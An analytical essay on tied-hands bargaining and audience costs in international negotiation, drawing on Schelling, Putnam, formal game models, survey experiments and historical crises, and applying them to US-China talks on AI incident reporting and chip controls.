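Negotiators often tell the other side that they would gladly agree but could never get the terms approved at home. Putnam quotes an experienced British diplomat who called this "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation." Because the claim is so common, it is weak evidence that a senate or ministry really would refuse. The negotiator may simply want more. The other side has to work out which is true, usually while knowing less about the negotiator's domestic politics than the negotiator does.

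### Schelling's argument

A leader can gain leverage by claiming that their hands are tied. Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), writing that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands."

Suppose a law fixes the terms that American negotiators may accept, and Congress will not meet again in time to change it. The foreign government can see that pressing harder is useless, so it will accept those terms if it prefers them to no deal. American negotiators with full discretion would have faced more pressure and might have made concessions.

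Schelling's argument works only if the constraint is "manifest," because a foreign government that can't see it, or doesn't believe in it, will keep pressing. Schelling also warned that a negotiator may get stuck in a position that the other side can't accept. Putnam's example is the Falkland Islands, over which Britain and Argentina went to war in 1982 after domestic opposition in one capital or the other had blocked several tentative agreements.

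During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and Jimmy Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would put approval at risk. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than needed. The warnings were therefore true, though it is hard to know how much they improved the American terms.

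Putnam adds that a negotiator shouldn't make the politics at home sound too difficult. If the other side doubts that any deal can pass, it may walk away or ask for extra compensation for the risk. The negotiator does best by convincing the other side that the proposed deal will certainly pass but that one slightly less favorable to the negotiator's own side will fail. Putnam calls a win-set with this sharp cutoff "kinky." Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see Helmut Schmidt, and later explained his own political problems to Schmidt at length. Schmidt came away believing that Carter couldn't free oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

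### What the formal models added

In the 1990s political scientists began to model Schelling's argument as formal games. They found that the advantage exists only under some assumptions.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, modeled uncertainty about what ratifiers will accept when only one of the two negotiators needs ratification. If that negotiator knows what they will accept and the foreign government doesn't, the constraint may or may not improve his terms. It doesn't endanger ratification, because he won't sign a deal he knows will fail. If he is also unsure, he can sign in good faith and lose the vote. He may still gain on average, since better terms in the deals that pass can outweigh the failures.

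Iida took the constraint as given, but Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asked when a negotiator would choose to create one by giving someone at home a veto. He found that negotiators would do this for a surprisingly wide range of veto holders. The exception is a veto holder with extreme views, far from the negotiator's own, when foreigners are unsure what the negotiator wants. Giving someone a veto helps partly because a foreign government that doesn't know what a president wants can learn something from the kind of person the president chooses. A real veto can therefore still be a bargaining tactic.

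A hawkish legislature can also push the terms past what the leader wants. This could not happen in the invented example of the incident channel, because everyone in Washington preferred higher numbers without limit. Suppose instead that the president's favorite rules are at 60, and that he and China's leader would settle at 50 if left alone. If the Senate insists on 60, he gets exactly what he wants, but if it insists on 75, the terms are 15 points from his favorite, which is worse for him than 50. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, similarly concluded that pointing to a hawkish legislature helps the executive in trade deals only if the legislature is not too hawkish.

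They then added an election, after which the executive can predict the legislature's preferences only imperfectly. In this version, a wider gap between the executive's and the legislature's preferences makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country, which is the opposite of what Schelling's argument suggests.

In all these models, one side has no difficult ratifiers, or almost none. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, gave both negotiators a constraint. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first side gets a better deal than if neither had a constraint, and the other side gets a worse one. This supports Schelling. But Tarar also found that when the negotiators are unsure about each other's constraints, the result can reverse completely, and delay can leave both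 sides worse off than if neither had a constraint.

A simplified example, not Tarar's own model, shows how this can happen. On the original scale, two leaders without ratifiers settle at 50 and gain 30 each. Now the US leader says the Senate will not ratify anything below 60. Beijing thinks there is an even chance that he is bluffing and that the Senate would ratify 50. If Beijing accepts 60 immediately, it gains 20. If it offers 50 instead, a refusal would delay the deal and cut both sides' gains by 30 percent.

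A bluffing US leader accepts 50, because 50 now is worth 30 to him and 60 after a delay is worth only 28. A leader whose Senate really needs 60 has to refuse. Beijing then believes him and concedes 60, but the delay has reduced the gains to 28 for the US leader and 14 for China's. Both would have gained more if the Senate had no say. Beijing was still right to test the claim, because testing brings it 22 on average and giving in immediately brings 20. It would stop testing only if it thought the chance of a bluff was below 37.5 percent. A leader who is telling the truth about his constraints can therefore lose if the other side has heard too many bluffs.

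*Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996) presents a later model in which constraints on both sides lead to relatively equal terms. Humphreys' model, in which ratifiers can reject a deal and wait for a better one, is more favorable to Schelling. Humphreys finds that the bargaining advantage of being constrained holds across a very general class of games in which the status quo is costly, except in extreme cases where negotiators are very impatient and benefits are hard to divide.

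None of the AI agreements so far has needed a formal vote, so elections may matter more than ratification. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) treats voters as the main domestic constraint. It finds that if voters choose leaders based on what they expect them to do next, hawks may reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, may accept worse deals than doves would.

### When both leaders make public vows

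A leader can also create a constraint by making a public promise. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar studied this in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005). In their model, each leader can announce a demand to the public before the talks begin, and a leader who then accepts less suffers political damage at home. This constraint can exist even if no legislature objects to the deal.

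On the scale from the earlier example, again with invented numbers, the US leader can vow to get at least 60, and China's leader can vow to accept nothing above 40. Breaking a vow carries a penalty of 8, however large the shortfall. Walking away carries no penalty, since each leader has promised only to refuse bad terms.

If both leaders stay silent, they settle at 50 and gain 30 each. If only the US leader vows, his gain from any deal below 60 falls by 8, and the highest product of the two leaders' gains from such a deal is 676. A deal at 60 gives him 40 and China's leader 20, for a product of 800, so under Nash's rule they settle at 60. If only China's leader vows, they settle at 40 for the same reason.

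If both leaders make vows, no deal can keep both. In a deal at 50, each leader gains 30 but loses 8 for breaking a vow, which leaves 22 each and a product of 484. In a deal at 60, the US leader keeps the vow and gains 40, while China's leader breaks one and nets 12, for a product of 480. Nash's rule selects the deal with the highest product, so it narrowly favors 50.

| Gains (US leader, China's leader) | China's leader is silent | China's leader vows 40 |
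|---|---|---|
| US leader is silent | 30, 30 | 20, 40 |
| US leader vows 60 | 40, 20 | 22, 22 |

The US leader does better by vowing, whatever China's leader does. He gets 40 instead of 30 if the other is silent, and 22 instead of 20 if the other vows. China's leader faces the same choice, so both vow. They reach the same deal they would have reached in silence, at 50, but each ends up 8 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both like less than another available one. Leventoğlu and Tarar found this pattern when the two leaders face fairly similar penalties for breaking a vow.

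A higher penalty for breaking a vow makes things worse. If the penalty is 35 points and both leaders have made a vow, a deal at 50 leaves each of them 5 points worse off than no agreement, and any other deal is worse for at least one of them. They can't agree on anything, although both would have accepted any number from 20 to 80 before they vowed. At any penalty above 10, a leader who knows that the other has already vowed does better to stay silent and take 20. Each leader therefore has a reason to vow first, which creates a risk that both will do so before either has heard the other.

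A vow is useless if the leader loses very little by breaking it. Suppose China's leader alone vows to accept no more than 40, and would lose only 2 points by breaking that vow. Nash's rule now picks 49, which is one point better for him than the outcome without a vow. But he loses two points for breaking his vow, so he would have done better not to make it.

These results give negotiators a reason for secrecy. If neither leader has announced a number, both can accept 50 without political damage at home. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, extended the argument to military crises. They showed that when both sides make public commitments, bargaining can end in war even if each side knows everything relevant about the other.

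So far, neither government has publicly vowed to get specific terms for the incident channel. Trump's vagueness about "minimum guardrails" makes it hard to know what he and Xi agreed, but it also leaves him free to accept a wide range of terms without breaking a promise. Researchers have used experiments with voters to try to measure how much a broken promise hurts a leader.

### The record of real negotiations

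For a long time, the theory had much less evidence behind it than readers might have expected from its mathematics. König and Slapin point out that Milner and Rosendorff's article reported only one real case, the near failure of the North American Free Trade Agreement in the US Congress and the Canadian parliament. Another model's only illustration was an imaginary trade negotiation between the United States and Japan.

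The best-known collection of cases, *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, edited by Peter Evans and colleagues, gives little support to Schelling's view. Its eleven studies range from nuclear disarmament to human rights and trade. In the last chapter, Evans concluded that leaders rarely tried to tie their own hands and seldom gained much when they did. Eleven studies are too few for a reliable success rate, and Evans's conclusion is about deliberate attempts, not constraints that already existed.

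Leaders may avoid tying their hands because it takes away their own choices. Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that states making military threats don't usually tie their hands, since they want to be able to back down from a war they would regret. A leader negotiating over AI risks much less than a war, but also has reason to keep a decent compromise available.

Evidence from the European Union is somewhat better for Schelling. In the talks on the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, fifteen governments started from a long draft and dropped about half of its issues to reach a consensus. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) examined whether domestic ratifiers influenced which issues remained. Hug and König expected governments to drop more issues in areas where more ratifiers preferred the status quo. According to König and Slapin, one of the study's findings was that countries with domestic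 constraints in more areas of the treaty gained more.

Hug and König's model also shows that a reluctant parliament helps a government in negotiations only on clauses the government itself dislikes. The government can then demand that other governments drop the clause. If the government wants a clause but its parliament is reluctant, it loses that clause.

König and Slapin added institutional and procedural questions to the data, bringing the total to well over 200 issues. They inferred parliamentary parties' positions from a survey of the parties' voters taken around the time of the talks, so the measure didn't depend on who won. Countries with a hawkish parliament and a moderate division between government and parliament tended to do best, while those with a deep division did poorly. This fits Milner and Rosendorff's finding that a legislature can be too hawkish to be useful.

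The survey measure is rough, because parties don't always follow their voters. The European setting was also unusually favorable to tied-hands claims. Every government had to ratify the treaty, everyone knew the voting rules, and the same governments would soon be negotiating again. In ordinary EU lawmaking, by contrast, domestic constraints gave governments little extra bargaining power across 66 legislative decisions. Under pressure from their chocolate makers, ministers from Belgium and France delayed a directive on vegetable fats in chocolate for many years, but the EU still passed it in 2000, allowing chocolate containing the fats to be sold throughout the union.

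A failed vote is much more convincing than a leader's warning that a vote would fail. In June 1992, 50.7 percent of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which their government had signed. By December the other governments had agreed to exempt Denmark from the single currency and defense cooperation, among other things. The Danes approved the treaty in a second referendum in 1993. Putnam had already suggested that a negotiator might submit a trial agreement at home to prove that it would fail. The Danish government hadn't planned to lose, which made the proof stronger. But its partners could have decided to go ahead without Denmark instead of making concessions.

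### Leaders with few constraints at home

If difficult ratifiers are an advantage, leaders without them should get worse terms. Putnam accepts this conclusion. For example, he expected Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, whose position at home was relatively weak, to get a better bargain from foreign creditors in the 1980s debt crisis than Mexico's more secure president, Miguel de la Madrid. He also suggests that in a pure dispute over terms, a country might do best to send "a mere clerk" to negotiate.

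The AI talks have moved forward mainly when Trump and Xi met, and each is the person on his side least able to claim that his hands are tied. Xi can't easily say that somebody in Beijing would stop him from signing a political commitment. He could more plausibly say that Chinese agencies would struggle to carry it out, but Americans have no way to check how much those agencies resist.

Xi can still bargain from strength overall, because a leader who doesn't want a deal needs no excuse to refuse one. In the worked example, a limit improved the leader's terms more when it was his own than when a ratifier set it at the same number. Chinese officials showed this kind of strength when they limited orders of Nvidia's H200 chips without having to claim that a legislature prevented them from buying.

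Trump can't credibly tell Xi that congressional Republicans would block a deal on subjects where they follow him, which probably include a hotline or an exchange of testing methods. The claim is more credible for chips, because members of both parties want tighter controls. After January he will also face a Democratic majority. This should make his claims that Congress constrains him more believable, but he will know less about what the new Congress would accept. If Milner and Rosendorff are right, that uncertainty could hurt him more than the added credibility helps.

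His public vows probably do little to bind him. Two days after his September remark about leaving AI alone, his administration announced the dialogue and the incident channel, and he doesn't seem to have suffered politically at home. An opponent who saw this will treat his next public limit as an opening position, much like the vow in the example that carried a penalty of only 2 for breaking it.

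### A test for tied-hands claims

The later models and Schelling's condition that a constraint must be visible to the other side suggest four questions to ask when a negotiator says that someone at home would refuse a deal.

1. Can the other government see the constraint for itself?
2. Would the evidence be costly to fake?
3. Is the constraint outside the leader's control?
4. Does it leave a deal that both sides prefer to no agreement?

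A voting rule in a constitution passes the first question easily, but an account of what was said in a closed meeting does not. Byrd's trip to Bonn falls in between, because Schmidt could question a senator who knew Congress, but Carter had chosen the senator.

The second question is what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. Any leader can give an angry speech, whether or not the anger at home is real. It is much harder to arrange a recorded vote in which members of the opposition also take part. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators signed an open letter warning Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel a nuclear agreement that Congress hadn't approved. Barack Obama was trying to get the agreement, so he plainly had not staged the letter, and Iran could learn something from it about how long his promise might last.

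Carter's claim about oil looks weaker on the third question. Congress did oppose freeing oil prices, but Carter eventually freed them without a vote, and his own political interests were part of the constraint he described to Schmidt. Leaders may also create a veto on purpose, as Mo's model shows.

The last question is whether the claimed limit leaves any deal the other side could accept. A limit that rules out every such deal amounts to a refusal. If the claim is true, the talks should end or change subject. If the limit leaves some room, it is a bargaining position, and the other government has to decide whether the remaining deals are worth having. Putnam notes that a limit at an obvious point, such as an equal split, is more believable because such a deal is easier to defend at home.

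A claim can fail this test and still be true. For example, a Chinese agency may be blocking a clause even though nobody outside Beijing can see it. Failing only means that the other side shouldn't make concessions based on the claim until it has better evidence.

### Applying the test to the AI talks

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of either government telling the other in the AI talks that its ratifiers would block a particular term. The published readouts contain no such claim, and officials have not described one in public. Officials may well have made such claims in private.

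The closest American statement to a tied-hands claim is Bessent's complaint in November that Commerce controlled the export blacklist, but he was criticizing a colleague on American television, not bargaining with Beijing. As a tied-hands claim, it would have failed the third question within days, when the White House overrode Commerce on remote access to chips. Trump's statement in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI isn't a tied-hands claim either, because he was describing his own preference.

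The test is still useful for claims that negotiators are likely to make. The first row of this table gives the real claim from Panama for comparison, and the other rows give hypothetical ones.

| Claim | Visible? | Costly to fake? | Outside the leader's control? | Leaves a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1970s: 67 senators must accept the canal treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US: Congress won't allow Blackwell chip sales | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if the ban becomes law | Yes, unless Beijing insists on the chips |
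| US: the Senate would reject a limit on training | Partly | Not yet, since it has never voted on one | Partly | Yes, for weaker promises |
| China: security agencies won't allow detailed incident reports | No | No | Probably not | Yes, for short warnings |

The claim about Blackwell chips is the strongest that Trump could make, because Beijing can read the bills in Congress and see that both parties support them. But the White House helped Nvidia defeat a different chip measure in 2025, so until the new restrictions become law, Chinese negotiators can reasonably ask why Trump doesn't do the same again. The claim also covers only chips, so a US negotiator who cited those bills to refuse an incident report would be claiming more than the bills support.

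A claim that the Senate would block a limit on AI training is harder to judge. The two-thirds rule for treaties is public and can't be faked, but Trump could make a political commitment without a vote, and Beijing might reply that it would accept one. American negotiators would do better to argue that the president lacks clear legal power to enforce such a commitment, since Chinese lawyers could check that for themselves.

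Chinese negotiators could point to a law as well. China's legislature tightened the state secrets law in 2024, and details of a failed AI model might fall under it. Americans can read the law, so the constraint is partly visible. But Chinese authorities decide what counts as a secret, and Xi could tell them to clear a category of incident reports. Before the channel opens, an American negotiator could ask Beijing to clear a short list of facts, such as the type of incident and whether it is still spreading. If Chinese officials refuse even that, the secrets law is probably not the main obstacle.

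Beijing can also doubt whether Washington can deliver. Putnam points out that a negotiator has an incentive to exaggerate such doubts, because uncertainty about ratification justifies asking for more in return. The doubt has a real basis here, because any later president could quietly drop a political commitment and Trump's term ends in January 2029. How much more China can justifiably ask for depends on what is being exchanged. Early warnings about dangerous incidents would be useful to China even if they stopped in 2029. But China would be making a poor trade if it made a concession it couldn't reverse, such as revealing how a model works, for a promise that might last two years.

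## What leaders pay at home for backing down

A public vow binds a leader only if breaking it would hurt the leader at home. Political scientists call this harm an audience cost. In models such as the vow game, the modeler picks a number for it. Measuring it for real leaders is harder, and the two main kinds of evidence, survey experiments and histories of past crises, give rather different impressions.

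### How a public threat can convince a rival

Two governments in a dispute each want to know how far the other will go, but neither can find out by asking, because a government that would give way has good reason to deny it. Fearon (1994) argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that leaders can reveal their intentions by confronting each other in public. In his model, each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and backing down hurts a leader more the longer the confrontation goes on.

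Suppose a president demands that a rival withdraw its troops from a third country. In this invented example, success is worth 9 points to him, quietly dropping the demand 0, and fighting −4. If the rival refuses, he will drop the demand, because 0 is better than −4. The rival can work this out, so it refuses.

Now suppose the president makes a public threat, and backing down would lose him 6 points at home. If the rival refuses, the president can retreat for −6 or fight for −4, so he fights over a stake that he would not have fought for without the threat. A rival that would rather withdraw than fight now has a reason to withdraw.

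A different president would lose 10 points by fighting. Even after making a threat, he would rather retreat and lose 6, so his threat is a bluff. Bluffing is worthwhile only if he thinks the rival is more than 40 percent likely to give way. At exactly 40 percent, the expected gain (0.4 × 9) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 6). If he lost nothing by retreating, he would bluff whenever he thought the rival might give way. A higher audience cost therefore discourages bluffs, and a rival learns more from the threats leaders still make.

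As with rival vows, both leaders can lock themselves in, and they may then fight a war that neither wanted at the start.

Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and he expected democracies to have this advantage. But the mechanism works only if people at home would notice a retreat, disapprove of it, and be able to punish the leader, and if the rival government knows all this.

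Backing down also has to hurt the leader politically more than carrying out the threat would. If voters dislike a retreat but dislike a war even more, the threat isn't credible. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck pointed out that the best-known early experiment did not make this comparison. They ran two large experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

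### What American experiments have measured

Michael Tomz published that early experiment in 2007. He surveyed 1,127 American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades its neighbor. Some respondents read that the US president stayed out from the beginning. Others read that the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing when the invasion continued. The invasion succeeded in both versions and no American troops fought, so the only difference was whether the president had made a threat.

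About a third of respondents disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat, a difference of 16 percentage points. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, they tended to mention the president's inconsistency, the damage to credibility, or general incompetence.

These answers fit Fearon's theory, but the 16 points could include people who disliked the threat itself. Someone who thinks the United States should keep out of foreign wars may disapprove as soon as the president threatens one. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated these two reactions by adding a third group, who read that the president made the threat and carried it out. If *A* is average approval, then

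*A*(stay out) − *A*(back down) = [*A*(stay out) − *A*(follow through)] + [*A*(follow through) − *A*(back down)].

The left side is the total cost that Tomz measured. The first bracket is what Kertzer and Brutger call the belligerence cost, the approval a leader loses for threatening force at all. The second is the inconsistency cost, which Fearon's theory requires. With invented approval ratings of 4.6 for staying out, 4.2 for following through and 3.4 for backing down, the total cost would be 1.2, made up of a belligerence cost of 0.4 and an inconsistency cost of 0.8.

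The total drop in approval in their experiment was 1.36 points on a seven-point scale, based on 451 respondents. The researchers concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about consistency. Hawks mainly punish inconsistency and doves mainly punish belligerence, so two presidents who back down from the same threat can lose different amounts of approval depending on who supports them.

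The separation is imperfect because a president who follows through has also used force, so the first bracket combines dislike of the threat with dislike of the fighting.

*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports a much larger repetition of the study in seven democracies, with 14,183 respondents in the comparison between backing down and staying out. Leaders who backed down lost approval in every country, from 0.29 points in India to 0.91 in Germany. The American figure was 0.64, less than half the original estimate. The gap is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version left out the president's party and used a different pool of respondents, which may account for some of the difference.

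The total cost therefore seems real, though smaller than the first studies suggested. The belligerence cost was much less stable and even reversed in some countries, where people preferred a leader who threatened and acted to one who stayed out.

*Audience Costs Among the British Public*, a survey of 2,235 people in Britain, also found that leaders face an audience cost for backing down and that its size varies. The study examined whether the cost depends on how far the crisis escalated, what kind of crisis it was, and what the prime minister said about it.

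Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) raises a more basic objection, that respondents who are told a leader backed down may change their minds about other things, such as whether the leader is competent. The standard design would count this as punishment for inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) makes a similar criticism of the earlier experiments and tries to separate incompetence from belligerence and inconsistency.

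The distinction matters to a rival deciding whether to believe a threat, though perhaps not to the leader, who is hurt by lost approval whatever the reason for it. If voters punish incompetence, a president who retreats for a good reason and explains it well may lose very little approval. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the case of an American president who cited new information when backing down. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reports that the audience cost became much smaller.

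Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump, so partisan loyalty may not give him another way to avoid those costs. His supporters evidently notice some broken threats, at least when a survey presents one to them directly.

That last condition is a weakness of all these experiments. Respondents rate the leader right after reading a few sentences about one crisis, whereas voters hear about it among many other stories, may get an explanation from a politician they trust, and may not vote for another two years. In separate work, Kertzer and his coauthors repeated several well-known political experiments with richer descriptions and found that the added detail made the effects smaller. The 16 points and the 0.64 points are probably closer to a maximum than to what a president would lose in an ordinary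 news week.

### The doubts of historians

If audience costs matter as much as Fearon thought, they should appear in the records of real crises. In a paper subtitled "A Penny, Not a Pound," Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any examples. They concluded that the effect is small.

They found that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory requires. Leaders warn of "grave consequences" without saying what they are or when they will follow, because they want to keep their options open while they learn what the other side will do. Such a warning is hard to break, because if it fails, the leader can say that the rival's action was not the kind he had warned about, that he got something else in return, or that a boycott or a bigger defense budget was the response he had meant. The Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet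 Union wasn't sending MiG fighters there.

Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had kept his word. They found no clear case in which a public opposed force but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it, which would be the best evidence for Fearon's argument. Where the public did punish leaders for retreating, it had usually wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

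In 1898, Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British public was furious, and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, who was inclined to be more flexible. The government then published its uncompromising letters to France. This is easy to mistake for a leader tying his own hands, but because the pressure came first, Salisbury would have suffered politically for retreating even if he had published nothing.

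Three of their main cases depart from the theory's predictions in different ways:

| Case | What happened | Problem for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Britain backed down after a clear ultimatum and a show of force | The public did not punish the government for it |
| Iran hostage crisis, 1979–1981 | The United States backed down and the public punished Jimmy Carter | It is hard to tell whether voters punished a broken threat or the failure to free the hostages |
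| Sino-Indian War, 1962 | China stood firm against a democracy's threats | The threats did not make China give way |

Suez is a debatable case because Prime Minister Anthony Eden resigned two months later, citing ill health. The Indian case is more relevant to talks with Beijing. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian governments don't understand democratic politics the way the theory assumes. People tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to explain its behavior by its character rather than its constraints. A Chinese official may therefore take an American threat as a sign of hostility without considering what Congress or the voters would do to a president who dropped it.

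Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 after studying about a dozen great-power crises. In a reply, Slantchev summarizes Trachtenberg as arguing that democratic leaders prefer to avoid statements that would tie their hands, that their opponents ignore such statements anyway, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

Defenders of the theory tell the historians that the largest audience costs should seldom appear in the record, because a leader who expects a large penalty will avoid threats he might have to abandon. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders sometimes do fail to carry out threats, and that anyone can check what then happened to those leaders. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the historians' ambivalence about the theory but argue that case studies are a poor way to test this mechanism.

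*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) instead uses the record of disputes to estimate how large each country's audience costs must be to explain its behavior. In these estimates, countries with higher costs start more disputes, and their opponents back down more often. Democracies tend to have higher costs, though the difference is smaller for those with a long-standing rival. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but if they are right, having a rival like China makes an American president's public threats less credible.

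The experiments and the histories can both be right. Americans seem to think less of a president who makes an empty threat, but a president can usually word the threat, or explain the retreat, so that few of them see the threat as empty.

### Who would punish a Chinese leader?

Slantchev also argues that the core theory does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. Chinese leaders do not face voters, but other people might be able to punish them for backing down.

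Jessica Weeks proposed in 2008 that in many authoritarian states the audience that can punish a leader for backing down is the elite, such as party officials or generals. They can create audience costs if they have a reason to punish the leader and can coordinate to do it, and if foreigners can see that they have this power. She tested the idea on military disputes by checking how often the target of a threat responded with military action. Targets did so about as often when the threat came from a single-party state as when it came from a democracy. They did so more often when it came from a personalist regime, where one ruler controls appointments and the security services.

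China has been a single-party state since 1949, but under Xi Jinping it has moved toward the personalist type. After his moves against two top generals, officials would find it dangerous to coordinate against him. By Weeks's reasoning, Xi's threats and promises should be less believable than those of his two predecessors, who shared power with colleagues. But her third condition was always doubtful for China, since foreigners see so little of the leadership's internal politics.

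The public is the other possible audience. Jessica Chen Weiss found that Beijing permits some nationalist protests and prevents others. Her two best-known cases both involve the United States.

On 7 May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, killing three Chinese citizens. The US government called the bombing a mistake. Large crowds demonstrated at American diplomatic buildings in several Chinese cities, and protesters in Beijing threw stones at the US embassy while the ambassador was inside. The Chinese government provided buses for students, and Vice President Hu Jintao endorsed lawful protests on television. The Chinese government also suspended talks with the United States on human rights and arms control.

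On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Many Chinese people were again angry at the United States, but this time the authorities prevented street protests. China released the crew after the American ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorized landing.

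Weiss argues that Washington could infer the government's intentions from both decisions. Anti-American protesters may turn to criticizing their own government, and police find it harder to clear the streets once the crowd has grown. A government that accepts this risk shows that it cares about the dispute and makes a soft compromise more dangerous for itself. When it prevents protests, it gives up this leverage and signals that it wants to settle.

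The contrast fits her argument, but two cases can't settle it. The government may have allowed the 1999 protests because it thought stopping them was riskier. The incidents also differed, because in 2001 China held an American crew, which gave it leverage without any protests. Snyder and Borghard object that a public angry about a bombing is expressing a hawkish preference rather than punishing a leader for inconsistency, so the protests aren't strictly about audience costs. Either way, an angry crowd is a problem for a Chinese leader deciding whether to compromise.

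### Survey experiments in China

Three teams have studied how Chinese citizens react when their government backs down. Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen (2021) adapted the American design and found that respondents approved less of a Chinese government that made a threat and backed down than of one that made no threat. They linked this to concern about China's international reputation.

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) ran two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, and this added disapproval is an audience cost. But vague tough talk that led to nothing raised approval of the government. Chinese leaders can evidently gain support from the loose warnings that Snyder and Borghard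 found in crisis after crisis, and lose it only when they fail to carry out an explicit threat.

Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) studied how Beijing could justify backing down to the Chinese public. They described a confrontation over the East China Sea islands that both China and Japan claim, and gave different groups different official reasons for not using force. Several reasons made restraint more acceptable, including China's identity as a peaceful nation, the economic cost of a conflict, and mediation by the United Nations. An American military threat was a much less acceptable reason. Foreign pressure can therefore lead the Chinese public to reject a compromise it would otherwise have accepted from its own government.

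Survey respondents in China may hesitate to criticize the government. This caution affects every group in an experiment, so differences between groups are still informative, but it could make the measured loss of approval smaller than the real one. The larger problem, which also applies to surveys in the United States, is that respondents learned about the broken threat from a researcher. Outside a survey, the Chinese government has much more control than the US government over whether people hear about a broken threat at all.

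### How censorship weakens the signal

Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience cost theory implicitly assumes a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded. A Chinese leader who abandons a demand can have the original statement removed from websites, keep the retreat out of the news, and tell newspapers how to describe the result. Weiss and Dafoe found that official stories about future success raised approval of present restraint, so the government's description of a retreat matters even when people know what happened.

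This helps the leader at home but makes his threats less useful abroad. In the example that opened this section, a penalty of 6 points convinced the rival because the president couldn't avoid it. If he could cut the penalty to 2 by controlling the news, he would rather retreat than fight, which is worth −4 to him. A rival that knew this would refuse his demand again.

Beijing sometimes draws attention to domestic opinion. In 2018 the Chinese government asked the public how it should respond to Trump's tariff threats, and later said that the public supported its retaliation. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), which describes this episode, also quotes Xi as saying that public support concerns the party's "survival or extinction." It is hard for outsiders to know how much this means, because a government that collects the comments, publishes the conclusions and censors the objections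 can nearly always report that the public agrees with it.

Weiss's argument about protests partly answers this difficulty, because foreign diplomats can see a crowd outside their embassy whatever the newspapers print. The strength of the signal depends on how hard it would be for the police to disperse the crowd. Chinese police have far better surveillance now than in 1999, which should make a permitted protest less risky for the government and therefore less convincing. But the protests against Covid controls in November 2022 spread to many cities before the police contained them, so some risk remains.

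### Promises on AI are a different case

Most of this evidence concerns threats to use military force. The talks on AI mainly involve concessions on technical terms and promises, such as promises to warn the other government of a serious incident. Snyder and Borghard examined only threats and say they take no position on whether promises work the same way.

The nearest evidence comes from trade. In December 2018, during the first US–China trade war, Trump postponed a tariff increase on China, and in February 2019 he extended the new deadline indefinitely. Casler and Clark (2021) begin *Trade Rage* with this puzzle. They told Americans about a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country, and varied whether the president did nothing, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. Respondents punished the president for making the threat but generally supported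 backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay for the tariffs.

Real events also suggest that the threat itself was unpopular. The Niskanen Center's *How the 1st Term Trade War Hurt Trump* cites research by Omer Solodoch and Edward Mansfield, which found that the announcement of the first trade war lowered Trump's approval before anyone had suffered economically. In other American survey evidence, however, respondents punished a president more for dropping a threat of sanctions than for dropping a military threat. People may therefore forgive a retreat mainly when carrying out the threat would raise their own bills, rather than in economic disputes generally.

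This doesn't help a president much with chip export controls. Most voters wouldn't notice the cost of a stricter ban, so they would have little reason to be grateful if he dropped the threat of one. Members of Congress who want tighter controls would object if he did.

Promises are more complicated, because people at home may want the leader to break them. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) gives the example of a worker who wants protection from imports. If the president promises other countries not to raise tariffs and then raises them, the worker gets the policy they wanted. In Chaudoin's experiment, people with firm opinions about trade barely reacted to news that a policy violated an international agreement, while those without firm opinions disapproved.

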